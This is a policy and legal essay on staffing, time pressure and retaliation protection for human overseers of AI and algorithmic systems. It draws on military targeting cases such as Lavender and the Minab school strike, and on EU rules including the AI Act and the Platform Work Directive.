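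Armed forces work out how many people each post needs. A console that somebody must watch at all times needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave. The US Navy calculates crew sizes from studies of the workload on each type of ship, but in 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Navy routinely assigned fewer sailors than those studies required and that many sailors were short of sleep.

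Commanders also depend on other people for information. In the United States, specialised analysts designate buildings as possible targets years in advance, according to a former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. The official says this process has several layers of oversight, but analysts may not look at an entry again until somebody considers a strike. Closer to the strike, civilian-harm teams help commanders check that targets are military sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). They also help draw up no-strike lists of places such as schools and religious sites, report where civilians are concentrated, and suggest smaller or more precise weapons.

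Article 82 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". The United States has not ratified the protocol but provides such advisers under its own policy. The treaty is about as vague as the AI Act, and a commander with a lawyer beside him may still get only thirty seconds of advice, as in the night strike that The Cove describes. But the treaty at least specifies a kind of expert, while Article 26(2) does not specify whom the recruiter can call when she suspects that a ranking is discriminatory.

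### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations about a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender reportedly rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

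The Israeli army denied this, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and the army has not opened its records.

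If the officers' figures are right, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 32 working days, and about 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Twenty seconds may well be enough to hear whether a voice on a telephone is male. That check would catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked the wrong man. A time limit therefore determines what a reviewer can check as well as how many cases she gets through. In 1.3 minutes, the recruiter can check whether an applicant has the right to work or lives near the store, but she probably can't judge whether ten years in a school kitchen has prepared him for the delicatessen counter.

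### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the military's initial investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. In June, President Trump said he did not think the United States was responsible.

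The official findings are still secret. According to Egypt Independent, Pentagon officials said they had given the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, which ran the war. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to withhold the report until after the November elections, and no public version had appeared by early December. The account below relies on journalists and mostly unnamed officials.

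The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that this change never reached the official target database. An analyst flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

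The officer who approved the target needed a second source that did not depend on that database entry, and more time with the entry would not have helped. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first imagery and intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start". Some experts want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

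Commanders may have had more warning than this account implies. CNN reported in July that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), 25 senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. It is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders had some of the support they needed and chose not to use it.

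Investigators examined whether AI or other software was to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). Earlier reports cited by The Decoder said that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, though The New York Times adds that Claude does not directly create targets. The error that reporters have documented is an old database entry, which would also have misled an officer working from a printed list. AI could have contributed indirectly, since a thousand suggestions in a day leave little time to question each one, but no published evidence links that pace to this target.

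The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. The Intercept (2026) reported that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and that the center is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. By March 2026 Central Command had only one person working on reducing civilian casualties, a US official told NPR (2026). A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of these cuts and of the defense secretary's emphasis on lethality.

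That claim goes further than the evidence. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, long before the cuts, and Bryant said the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked at the centre. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Current and former staff of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented the casualties in Iran. The cuts probably didn't cause the error, but removed one chance to catch it.

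Human Rights Watch (2026) noted after the strike that the laws of war require an attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the analysts and databases a commander has, but it would be strange to hold an armed force to a lower standard because it had dismissed the people who do the checking. The same applies to a deployer that blames its own understaffing for something an overseer missed.

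The AI Act covers part of the information problem separately. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the data going into a system must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention the age of the data, but outdated records are unlikely to be relevant. If the requirements for a job at the supermarket changed last spring and the tool still uses the old description, it will rank applicants against the old requirements. Someone needs to update the description and tell the recruiter about the change.

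### When every report agrees

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. His *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes the twentieth hour of a 27-hour firefight. By then his men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

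Ramos had training, the authority to decide, air support, good communications and experienced men. He had almost every kind of support listed, but not rest. He does not blame fatigue, and we cannot tell from one officer's recollection how much it mattered, but few employers would want someone twenty hours into a shift to make their most serious decisions.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources is wrong one time in ten. If they are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If two merely repeat the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and the person deciding will feel just as sure. Soldiers on the same ridge, looking through the same smoke and expecting the same enemy, are unlikely to be fully independent.

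The recruiter could easily face the same problem. She might see a low score, a summary written by the same software, and a note from a colleague who had read both. All three may come from one mistake, even though they look like separate opinions. The supermarket could fix this at little cost by having the second reviewer read the application before seeing the score.

Ramos thinks AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He accepts using a machine for support but objects to letting one make the lethal decision, particularly in close ground combat.

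### Who does the job in civilian organisations

There is little public evidence on who oversees AI in civilian organisations. McClune, in an opinion piece, writes that it is usually someone who already worked at the company. The Austrian employment service also used existing staff, letting its counsellors change an algorithm's classification of job seekers. Such people know the work and can often speak to the person affected, but they already have a full workload. If a counsellor must review 20 recommendations a day at four minutes each, she will spend 80 minutes on them, and the reviews will get shorter unless her employer reduces her other work.

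A central team, like the risk team that Uber said reviewed suspected fraud, can organise shifts and notice when the same error occurs in different places. But a reviewer at head office may not know local facts, such as that a store badly needs someone who can work nights.

Other organisations use contractors. McClune mentions the hundreds of contractors who grade answers from OpenAI's models, and cites a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI to do the work. Grading answers to train a model is different from overseeing a high-risk system, but a deployer could likewise end up paying for a human check that no human carried out. Article 26(2) requires "natural persons", who need not be employees, so a deployer may use contractors, but paying them per case rewards them for hurrying.

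Overseeing a busy system costs more than a little, although McClune argues that oversight should cost a little up front and save a great deal later. If an hour of a recruiter's paid time costs the supermarket €35, seven recruiters working eight-hour days cost €1,960 a day, or about €490,000 over 250 working days. Two recruiters cost €140,000 over the same period. If reading an application without the tool takes five minutes, a four-minute review of every recommendation cuts the work by only a fifth. Full review would therefore cancel most of the savings the company bought the tool for, which explains why a manager would prefer two reviewers to seven.

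The Commission expected human oversight to cost much less. The memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal estimated roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each deployer, depending on the use. At €35 an hour, that pays for 2,100 to 3,400 four-minute reviews, enough to cover the supermarket's tool for four to six days.

The estimate is more realistic for a small deployer. A family firm that receives 600 applications a year, not a day, needs 40 hours of review, which costs €1,400. Article 26 still requires the firm to assign oversight, and the firm's difficulty is finding expertise and cover. It may have only one person who understands both hiring and the tool, with no colleague to ask and nobody to replace her when she is ill. The firm could share a trained reviewer with others through a trade association. It could also pay the software company to review doubtful cases, but that company would then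 be judging its own product. If the firm's own reviewer is ill, it can also leave applications unranked until she returns, because it receives so few.

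## Whether overseers can override without being penalised

Suppose the supermarket hires enough recruiters and gives each four minutes per application. One recruiter reinstates 60 applicants in a month, more than any of her colleagues. At her annual review, her manager calls her slow and withholds her bonus. She can still override the tool, but she will probably do so less often next month.

### Four things an overseer might want

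Permission to override means the recruiter may change the tool's output. Protection from retaliation means her manager may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish her for doing so. Immunity would go further by sparing her any consequences even if her override was wrong. She might also want freedom from routine burdens. If accepting a rejection takes one click but reversing it requires a 200-word justification, the extra work discourages her from overriding even though nobody has punished her.

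An employer can grant any of these without the others. The supermarket could promise never to sack anyone for an override and still set a target of at most 2% overrides per recruiter.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires overseers to have "authority", which covers only permission to override. It does not mention dismissal, discipline, honest mistakes or targets, and neither does Recital 91. Article 14 requires a design that lets an overseer disregard the output "in any particular situation", but a provider can meet that requirement by adding an override button. Member states could fill the gap, because Article 2(11) allows them to keep or pass laws that better protect workers' rights where employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same.

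### The extra sentence in the Platform Work Directive

Four months after adopting the AI Act, the EU adopted a law that does protect overseers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that use software to organise other people's paid work. Article 10(2) requires their overseers to have the necessary "competence, training and authority", the same three words as in the AI Act, "including for overriding automated decisions". The next sentence bars platforms from dismissing them, disciplining them or subjecting them to "other adverse treatment" for doing this work.

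An employee who reviews suspected fraud for a ride-hailing platform therefore has a claim to protection that the supermarket's recruiter lacks. The clause is wider than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which protected overseers only when they overrode decisions or suggestions. The final wording should also cover an employee who reports, as part of her evaluation work, that the system discriminates.

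The directive does not mention immunity or paperwork. Its phrase "other adverse treatment" could plausibly cover a bonus that shrinks with each override, but a compulsory form would be harder to include. Article 10(2) does require platforms to provide enough staff for oversight, which should at least give overseers time to complete such a form.

An overseer may find it difficult to prove retaliation. Under Article 23, if a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive, the platform must prove that it had another reason. That rule protects people who perform platform work and does not expressly extend to the platform's overseers. Unless national law helps her, an overseer may have to prove her manager's motive herself, and few managers give frequent overrides as the reason in a dismissal letter.

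Platforms must also name contact people who explain automated decisions to couriers and drivers. Article 11 requires these people, like overseers, to have competence, training and authority, but it does not give them the protection from dismissal that the directive gives overseers.

### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

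Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) pointed out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December. France's labour minister had already said that France would be late. Szabová (2026) reports in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the main provisions of a Czech draft act should take effect on 1 January 2027.

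The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for being late with another directive, on whistleblower protection.

The delay matters to overseers because a directive does not by itself bind private employers. A reviewer at a private platform in Germany cannot rely on Article 10(2) directly against her employer, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with that article as far as they can.

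Italy's version shows what the clause could look like in practice. The draft that the government sent to parliament on 31 July (Camera dei deputati, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831*, 2026) would require platforms to give overseers the authority and autonomy to refuse or change automated decisions, with fines of €2,000 to €12,000 for failing to do so. An overseer who was dismissed, disciplined or otherwise harmed for doing her job could go to court or to the administrative authorities, and the labour inspectorate would fine the platform.

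The draft also links the directive to the AI Act in a way that could weaken the directive. If a platform's system counts as high-risk AI, the human oversight measures adopted under Article 14 of the AI Act would satisfy the platform's duty to provide competent people with authority. But Article 14 is mostly about how the provider designs the system, so a platform could argue that it has met a staffing duty by buying software with a good override function. That argument should not affect the protection from dismissal, which is in a separate paragraph. Parliament still had to give its opinion on the draft, so the decree that Italy adopted may differ.

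### What might protect the recruiter

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An employer may not dismiss, demote or negatively appraise someone for reporting a breach that she has reasonable grounds to believe is real. If she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

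But overriding an output is different from reporting a breach. If the tool ranks a former school cook too low and the recruiter moves her up, the recruiter has corrected a mistake, but there may have been no breach of the law, since even a lawful system makes errors. If the recruiter's manager then punishes her for such corrections, she could report that the supermarket denies its overseers the authority that Article 26(2) requires. The directive would protect her from retaliation for that report, but it would not restore the bonus she lost before making it. The supermarket also cannot breach the Article 26(2) duty until it applies in December 2027.

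National dismissal law helps the recruiter if her manager sacks her. Most EU countries require a valid reason, and a recruiter who followed the company's written rules on overriding has a good defence against a charge of misconduct. In Germany, however, general protection against dismissal begins only after six months and usually excludes firms with ten or fewer employees. Dismissal law also does little to stop a company from giving her worse shifts or letting her temporary contract expire. The German civil code forbids employers to disadvantage an employee for lawfully exercising her rights, but a court would first have to decide whether the authority in Article 26(2) is the recruiter's right or only the company's duty.

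She has a better case if she overrode the tool because it discriminated. In *Hakelbracht*, decided in June 2019, the Court of Justice considered the case of a Belgian shop manager who had interviewed a pregnant woman and found her suitable. The company refused to hire the woman because of her pregnancy, and it later dismissed the manager, who had told it that the refusal was illegal. The court held that EU law on equal treatment of women and men protects employees who support a victim of discrimination, even informally. A recruiter could probably rely on this ruling if she reinstated women after telling her employer that the tool marked them down for maternity leave, but not if she reinstated the school cook because the tool had misread the cook's experience.

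The GDPR offers a model for a more general rule. A company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing her tasks. German law goes further and allows dismissal only for serious cause. In June 2022 the Court of Justice accepted the German rule, provided that employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary abilities or fails to do the work.

Lawmakers could copy the ban on penalties and leave out the officer's freedom from instructions. A supermarket, for example, would struggle to hire people if it couldn't tell its recruiters what a job requires.

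New EU legislation might close the gap. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management (the use of software to direct or assess staff) that would cover workers in general. That month the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act that could cover the subject. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* page describes transparency and human oversight as requirements for algorithmic management, but the recruiter could not rely on a policy page in court.

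National governments could act sooner. In *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, Wray (2026) urges them to extend the directive's rights on algorithmic management to all workers when they write it into national law. If such an extension included Article 10(2) and covered decisions about job applicants, the recruiter would gain the same protection as a platform's overseer. As of May 2026, Germany was not planning to extend the rights beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

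### Does authority imply protection?

A lawyer for the recruiter might argue that Article 26(2) already protects her, in three steps:

1. Authority that brings punishment whenever a person uses it is not authority.
2. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers authority.
3. So deployers must not punish overseers for using it.

The second step restates the law, so the argument depends on the first, which research on platform work gives some support. Simet and Bacciarelli, of Human Rights Watch, describe research in a dozen countries in which drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. They could press "decline", but fear of the consequences made that option much less useful. Fear of being penalised could weaken the recruiter's power to reinstate applicants in the same way.

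Employers will object that they must be able to discipline bad judgment. A recruiter who reinstates her relatives, or who reverses rankings at random, is also using her authority. Many people hold authority and are accountable for how they use it. A manager, for example, has authority over her budget even though she can lose her job for wasting it.

This objection refutes the first step as worded, but a narrower version of that step still holds. The manager loses her job for spending badly, while the recruiter in the example lost her bonus for overriding often, before anyone had checked whether she was right. A company that penalises overrides regardless of their quality makes the authority to override almost useless. It can still discipline dishonesty, and it can move a recruiter to other work if a fair test shows that she adds more errors than she removes. The rule on data protection officers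 makes much the same distinction.

The other objection, that the legislature knew how to write a protection clause, is harder to answer. The Commission had proposed one for platform overseers in December 2021, a year before the Council of the EU put competence, training and authority into its version of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council then kept protection in the platform law and left it out of the AI Act. If "authority" already included protection, the extra sentence in Article 10(2) would be unnecessary. Article 11 also gives contact people authority without protection, which suggests that the two are separate.

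The two laws may protect overseers in different ways. The platform overseer can claim protection herself. The AI Act gives the recruiter no such claim, but a supermarket that punishes every override may still breach its own duty to assign people with the necessary authority. On this reading, a regulator could object to the bonus scheme, although the recruiter could not use Article 26(2) to recover her bonus. No court has ruled on this reading, but it seems the most defensible because it gives "authority" some practical meaning without adding a clause that the legislature left out.

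### When accepting is safer

A company can discourage overrides even if it never dismisses anyone. Let *p* be the recruiter's estimate of the chance that the tool's output is wrong. Let *L*a be the blame she expects for accepting a wrong output, *L*o the blame she expects for a wrong override, and *K* the burden on her of any override, right or wrong, such as a form or an argument with her manager.

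If she accepts the output, her expected blame is *p*·*L*a. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1−*p*)·*L*o + *K*. Overriding is better for her only if

*p*·*L*a > (1−*p*)·*L*o + *K*, which rearranges to *p* > (*L*o + *K*)/(*L*a + *L*o).

If she is blamed equally for both mistakes and overriding carries no extra burden, the threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever the tool is more likely wrong than right. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and she doubts 60 of its outputs. She thinks 20 of these have a 60% chance of being wrong, 20 a 75% chance and 20 a 90% chance, and her estimates are accurate. The table shows how many she overrides under different incentives.

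| Situation | *L*a | *L*o | *K* | Threshold | Overrides | Final errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 60 | 20 |
| Every override is a burden | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 40 | 24 |
| Little blame for accepting | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 20 | 34 |
| Both problems together | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.17 | 0 | 50 |

In the last row, she would accept an output she knew to be wrong, because no probability can exceed 1. This happens whenever *K* is at least as large as *L*a. If nobody blames her for going along with the tool, even a small burden will stop her from overriding it.

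A manager who checks only what share of the overseer's overrides are right would miss the problem. That share rises from 75% in the first row to 90% in the third, because the overseer acts only when she is nearly certain, but she leaves 14 more errors in place. The supermarket also has to check a sample of the outputs she accepted.

Protection from retaliation lowers *L*o, the blame for a wrong override. If the overseer's blame for accepting a wrong output is 0.2, cutting *L*o from 1 to 0.2 brings the threshold back to 0.5. But paperwork then has more effect. With both kinds of blame at 0.2, a paperwork burden *K* of only 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.75. A legal ban on retaliation could therefore achieve little in a company that still requires a long form for each override.

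The formula also shows the danger of immunity. If the overseer is blamed for accepting a wrong output but not for a wrong override, and overriding has no other downside for her, her threshold for overriding falls to zero and she protects herself by overriding at the slightest doubt. As the arithmetic on competence showed, needless overrides can quickly cancel out her corrections.

Nobody at a supermarket calculates blame precisely, and many recruiters care about the applicants. Concern for an applicant works like a higher *L*a, since a wrongful rejection then troubles the recruiter even if her manager never finds out. An employer shouldn't depend on this concern, because each correction still hurts the recruiter's own prospects.

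### Overriding in Poland, Spain and the United States

From 2014, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups based on a questionnaire. Each person's group determined what help they could receive. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. Explanations for the low figure included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

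Nobody knows how often the software was wrong. If it had been wrong in 5% of cases, the counsellors could have corrected at most 12% of its errors, even if every change they made was right. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in June 2018 because the government had set out the data the scheme used in a ministerial regulation instead of a statute. The ruling was not based on the counsellors' reluctance to intervene. Poland abolished the scheme in 2019.

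Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officials told The New York Times in 2024 that officers accept its score about 95% of the time. In January 2022 the system rated Lobna Hemid, who had reported her husband, as low risk. The police accepted the score, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

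There is no evidence that Spanish officers were punished for departing from VioGén, and changing 5% of its scores might be about right if the scores are good. But raising a woman's risk level commits the police to giving her more protection, which would add to the work of officers on a busy shift. An officer who accepts a low score can also blame the system if something goes wrong. In January 2025 Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, which dropped the old system's lowest risk category.

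The clearest reports of penalties for overriding come from American health insurance. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, including dismissal.

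For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers averaged the target over all of an employee's patients, she could give one patient an extra day only by cutting a total of about a day from the others' stays. Either way, she could formally disagree with the tool, but she was unlikely to keep her job if she did so often. UnitedHealth denied that nH Predict made coverage decisions and described it as a guide.

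Patients' families sued in the same month. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Since 2024, federal rules have required insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American health programme for older people, to base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm's prediction alone. These rules protect patients, but they do not forbid an insurer from disciplining an employee who sides with a patient.

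The three cases support different conclusions. The American reports describe an employer penalising departures from the tool. In Poland, fear of supervisors was one explanation among several, and the Spanish figure shows only that overrides were rare. A low override rate is a reason to investigate. To look for the cause, an employer could compare accepted outputs with the decisions of people who never saw the tool's answer.

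Overseers on platforms may have more decisions to correct. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and almost half of those said they were later cleared. If their accounts are accurate, a reviewer with no reason to fear her manager would often reverse such deactivations, and a target that kept overrides low would keep many people out of work for no good reason.

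### Obedience, refusal and calling a halt

Soldiers have a stronger duty to obey than any employee. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime under American military law, and a court-martial presumes that an order is lawful. The exception is a patently illegal order, which a soldier has both a right and a duty to refuse. Obeying such an order is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful.

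That exception rarely protects an operator who refuses to act on a machine's mistake. An order to fire at what the system has classified as a missile is not obviously criminal, even if the target is really a friendly aircraft. If an operator who doubts the classification refuses to fire and turns out to be wrong, he may face a court-martial and the loss of his unit. Directive 3000.09 contains no clause protecting an operator who declines to follow a system. American law forbids retaliation against service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but this protection, like the AI Act's, covers reporting and does not extend to overriding a system.

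Germany gives a soldier's conscience more weight. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him to captain. In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion on grounds of freedom of conscience. But the legal proceedings took about two years, and most overseers who think a system has made a mistake have no comparable objection of conscience.

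Armed forces also punish people for failing to act. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, commanders can be responsible for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew enough to expect them and did not do what they could to prevent them. American military law punishes neglect of duty more generally. The Army board that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted an engagement. Such rules raise *L*a in the formula, which makes passive acceptance less attractive, but they do not protect anyone who intervenes. An officer who expects blame either way may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards.

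Even a correct override can bring a reprimand. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. By his own account, his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log up to date during the incident. His case suggests that an employer could easily punish an override while giving another reason.

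Safety rules in military training come closest to what an overseer needs. On a US Army firing range, anyone who sees a danger must call a ceasefire, regardless of rank. In Air Force combat exercises, any participant can call "knock it off", and everyone must stop. The US Navy introduced "training time out", which lets any student or instructor stop an exercise, after a trainee rescue swimmer died in 1988 when instructors forced him back into the pool.

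These rules make it very easy to intervene, because the caller needs no permission and others must comply before anyone discusses whether the call was right. They do not fully protect the caller, since an instructor might still hold a halt against a student later. The rules work because stopping an exercise is nearly always safe. In combat, a halt can leave a ship open to the next missile, so armed forces do not give everyone the same power there.

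Civilian work is often more like the exercise than the battle, because pausing it does little harm. A supermarket can easily absorb a two-day hold on rejections, like the one suggested earlier for the recruiter, and a bank can usually wait before it refuses a loan. The company could let any recruiter call such a halt without giving reasons first, and could bar managers from counting halts or overrides in appraisals until someone has checked whether they were justified. Systems where waiting is dangerous, such as one that sends ambulances, would still need a faster procedure.

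## Enforcement: who checks, and who answers for a failure

A supermarket could deny its recruiter time, training and protection and still call her its human overseer. The company faces no consequences until somebody notices. Under the AI Act, national authorities do most of the checking. Armed forces mostly check themselves, but they can punish individuals.

### From a complaint to a fine

The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the AI Act and can order corrections, is the main civilian enforcer. According to Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), it acts after a system has reached the market and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

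A case might start with a rejected applicant who suspects that nobody read his application. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not owe him a decision. A complaint under the GDPR gives him stronger rights, because he can go to court if the data protection authority ignores it or leaves him without news for three months.

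The next step depends on national law. In Germany, that law is the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and electricity networks, responsible for supervising most companies, including supermarkets. According to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, the law came into force on 29 July 2026 and made the agency the central body for complaints. The agency can demand documents, enter business premises during normal working hours and carry out some checks remotely. It passes complaints about a bank's credit scoring to the financial regulator.

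Suppose the agency finds that one recruiter is responsible for 600 applications a day, which leaves her 39 seconds for each. It can fine the supermarket and order it to fix the problem, perhaps by adding staff or using the tool for fewer vacancies. Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that this maximum applies to breaches of deployers' duties under Article 26. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, so a chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Giving an authority false or incomplete information has a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

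Actual fines will probably be much smaller, because authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated. By the earlier figures, employing two recruiters instead of seven saves the supermarket €350,000 a year. If a typical fine were €1 million, a company that cared only about money would not hire the other five unless it expected at least a 35% chance of being fined each year. If the fine were €15 million, a 2.3% chance would be enough. Authorities are unlikely to fine a third of careless deployers every year, so small fines would deter few of them. An order to hire the missing recruiters would have more effect, because it would remove the saving.

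### What deployers must disclose

Some deployers must describe their oversight before they start using a high-risk system. Article 27 requires them to assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, the assessment must describe how the deployer will implement the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It therefore applies to the city that automates benefit refusals but not to the supermarket.

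The city could probably satisfy Article 27 by writing that a caseworker reviews each refusal and her manager approves any override. It would not have to name the caseworker or say whether she has ever caught an error.

Under Article 26(7), employers must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. If the supermarket wanted to use one to rank its shelf-stackers for promotion, it would have to tell its works council first. A German works council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense to assess AI, so it would be well placed to ask who will review the rankings. Outside applicants receive notice under Article 26(11), but neither notice has to mention the overseer.

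Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation when a decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could expose poor oversight. For example, a company that says a recruiter confirmed a rejection may struggle to explain what she considered.

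The fines in Article 99(4) do not cover breaches of Articles 27 and 86, so national law sets the penalties for these. Germany has set a maximum fine of €50,000 both for a missing or faulty impact assessment and for failing to provide an explanation.

### Public bodies and their supervisors

Article 99(8) lets each country decide how far authorities may fine public bodies. Germany has ruled out such fines, so the €50,000 penalty for a missing impact assessment can apply to a bank but not to a city. The argument for this exemption is that fining a city only moves taxpayers' money between public budgets. But a fine also hurts the department that pays it, and other countries have used such fines to enforce data protection law. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on childcare benefit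 claimants.

German authorities can still order a public body to change its practices, normally after hearing from the office that supervises it. But the Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to use its enforcement powers against federal tax offices. If the two cannot agree within a set period, the ministry takes over the case and decides whether its own tax offices have broken the law.

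Supervision of high-risk AI systems in policing, migration and the courts is also disputed. Germany assigns it to an independent chamber within the agency, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents. An expert quoted in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* objected that the Act assigns these sensitive areas to data protection authorities. The Act also allows another body that meets the same conditions of independence, so the objection depends on whether the chamber's three members, all senior officials of a federal agency, are independent enough to meet them.

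Most governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing any authority. In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, twelve had partial arrangements and six had none, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Germany passed its law the following month. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* page marks some contact points as awaiting a final national decision.

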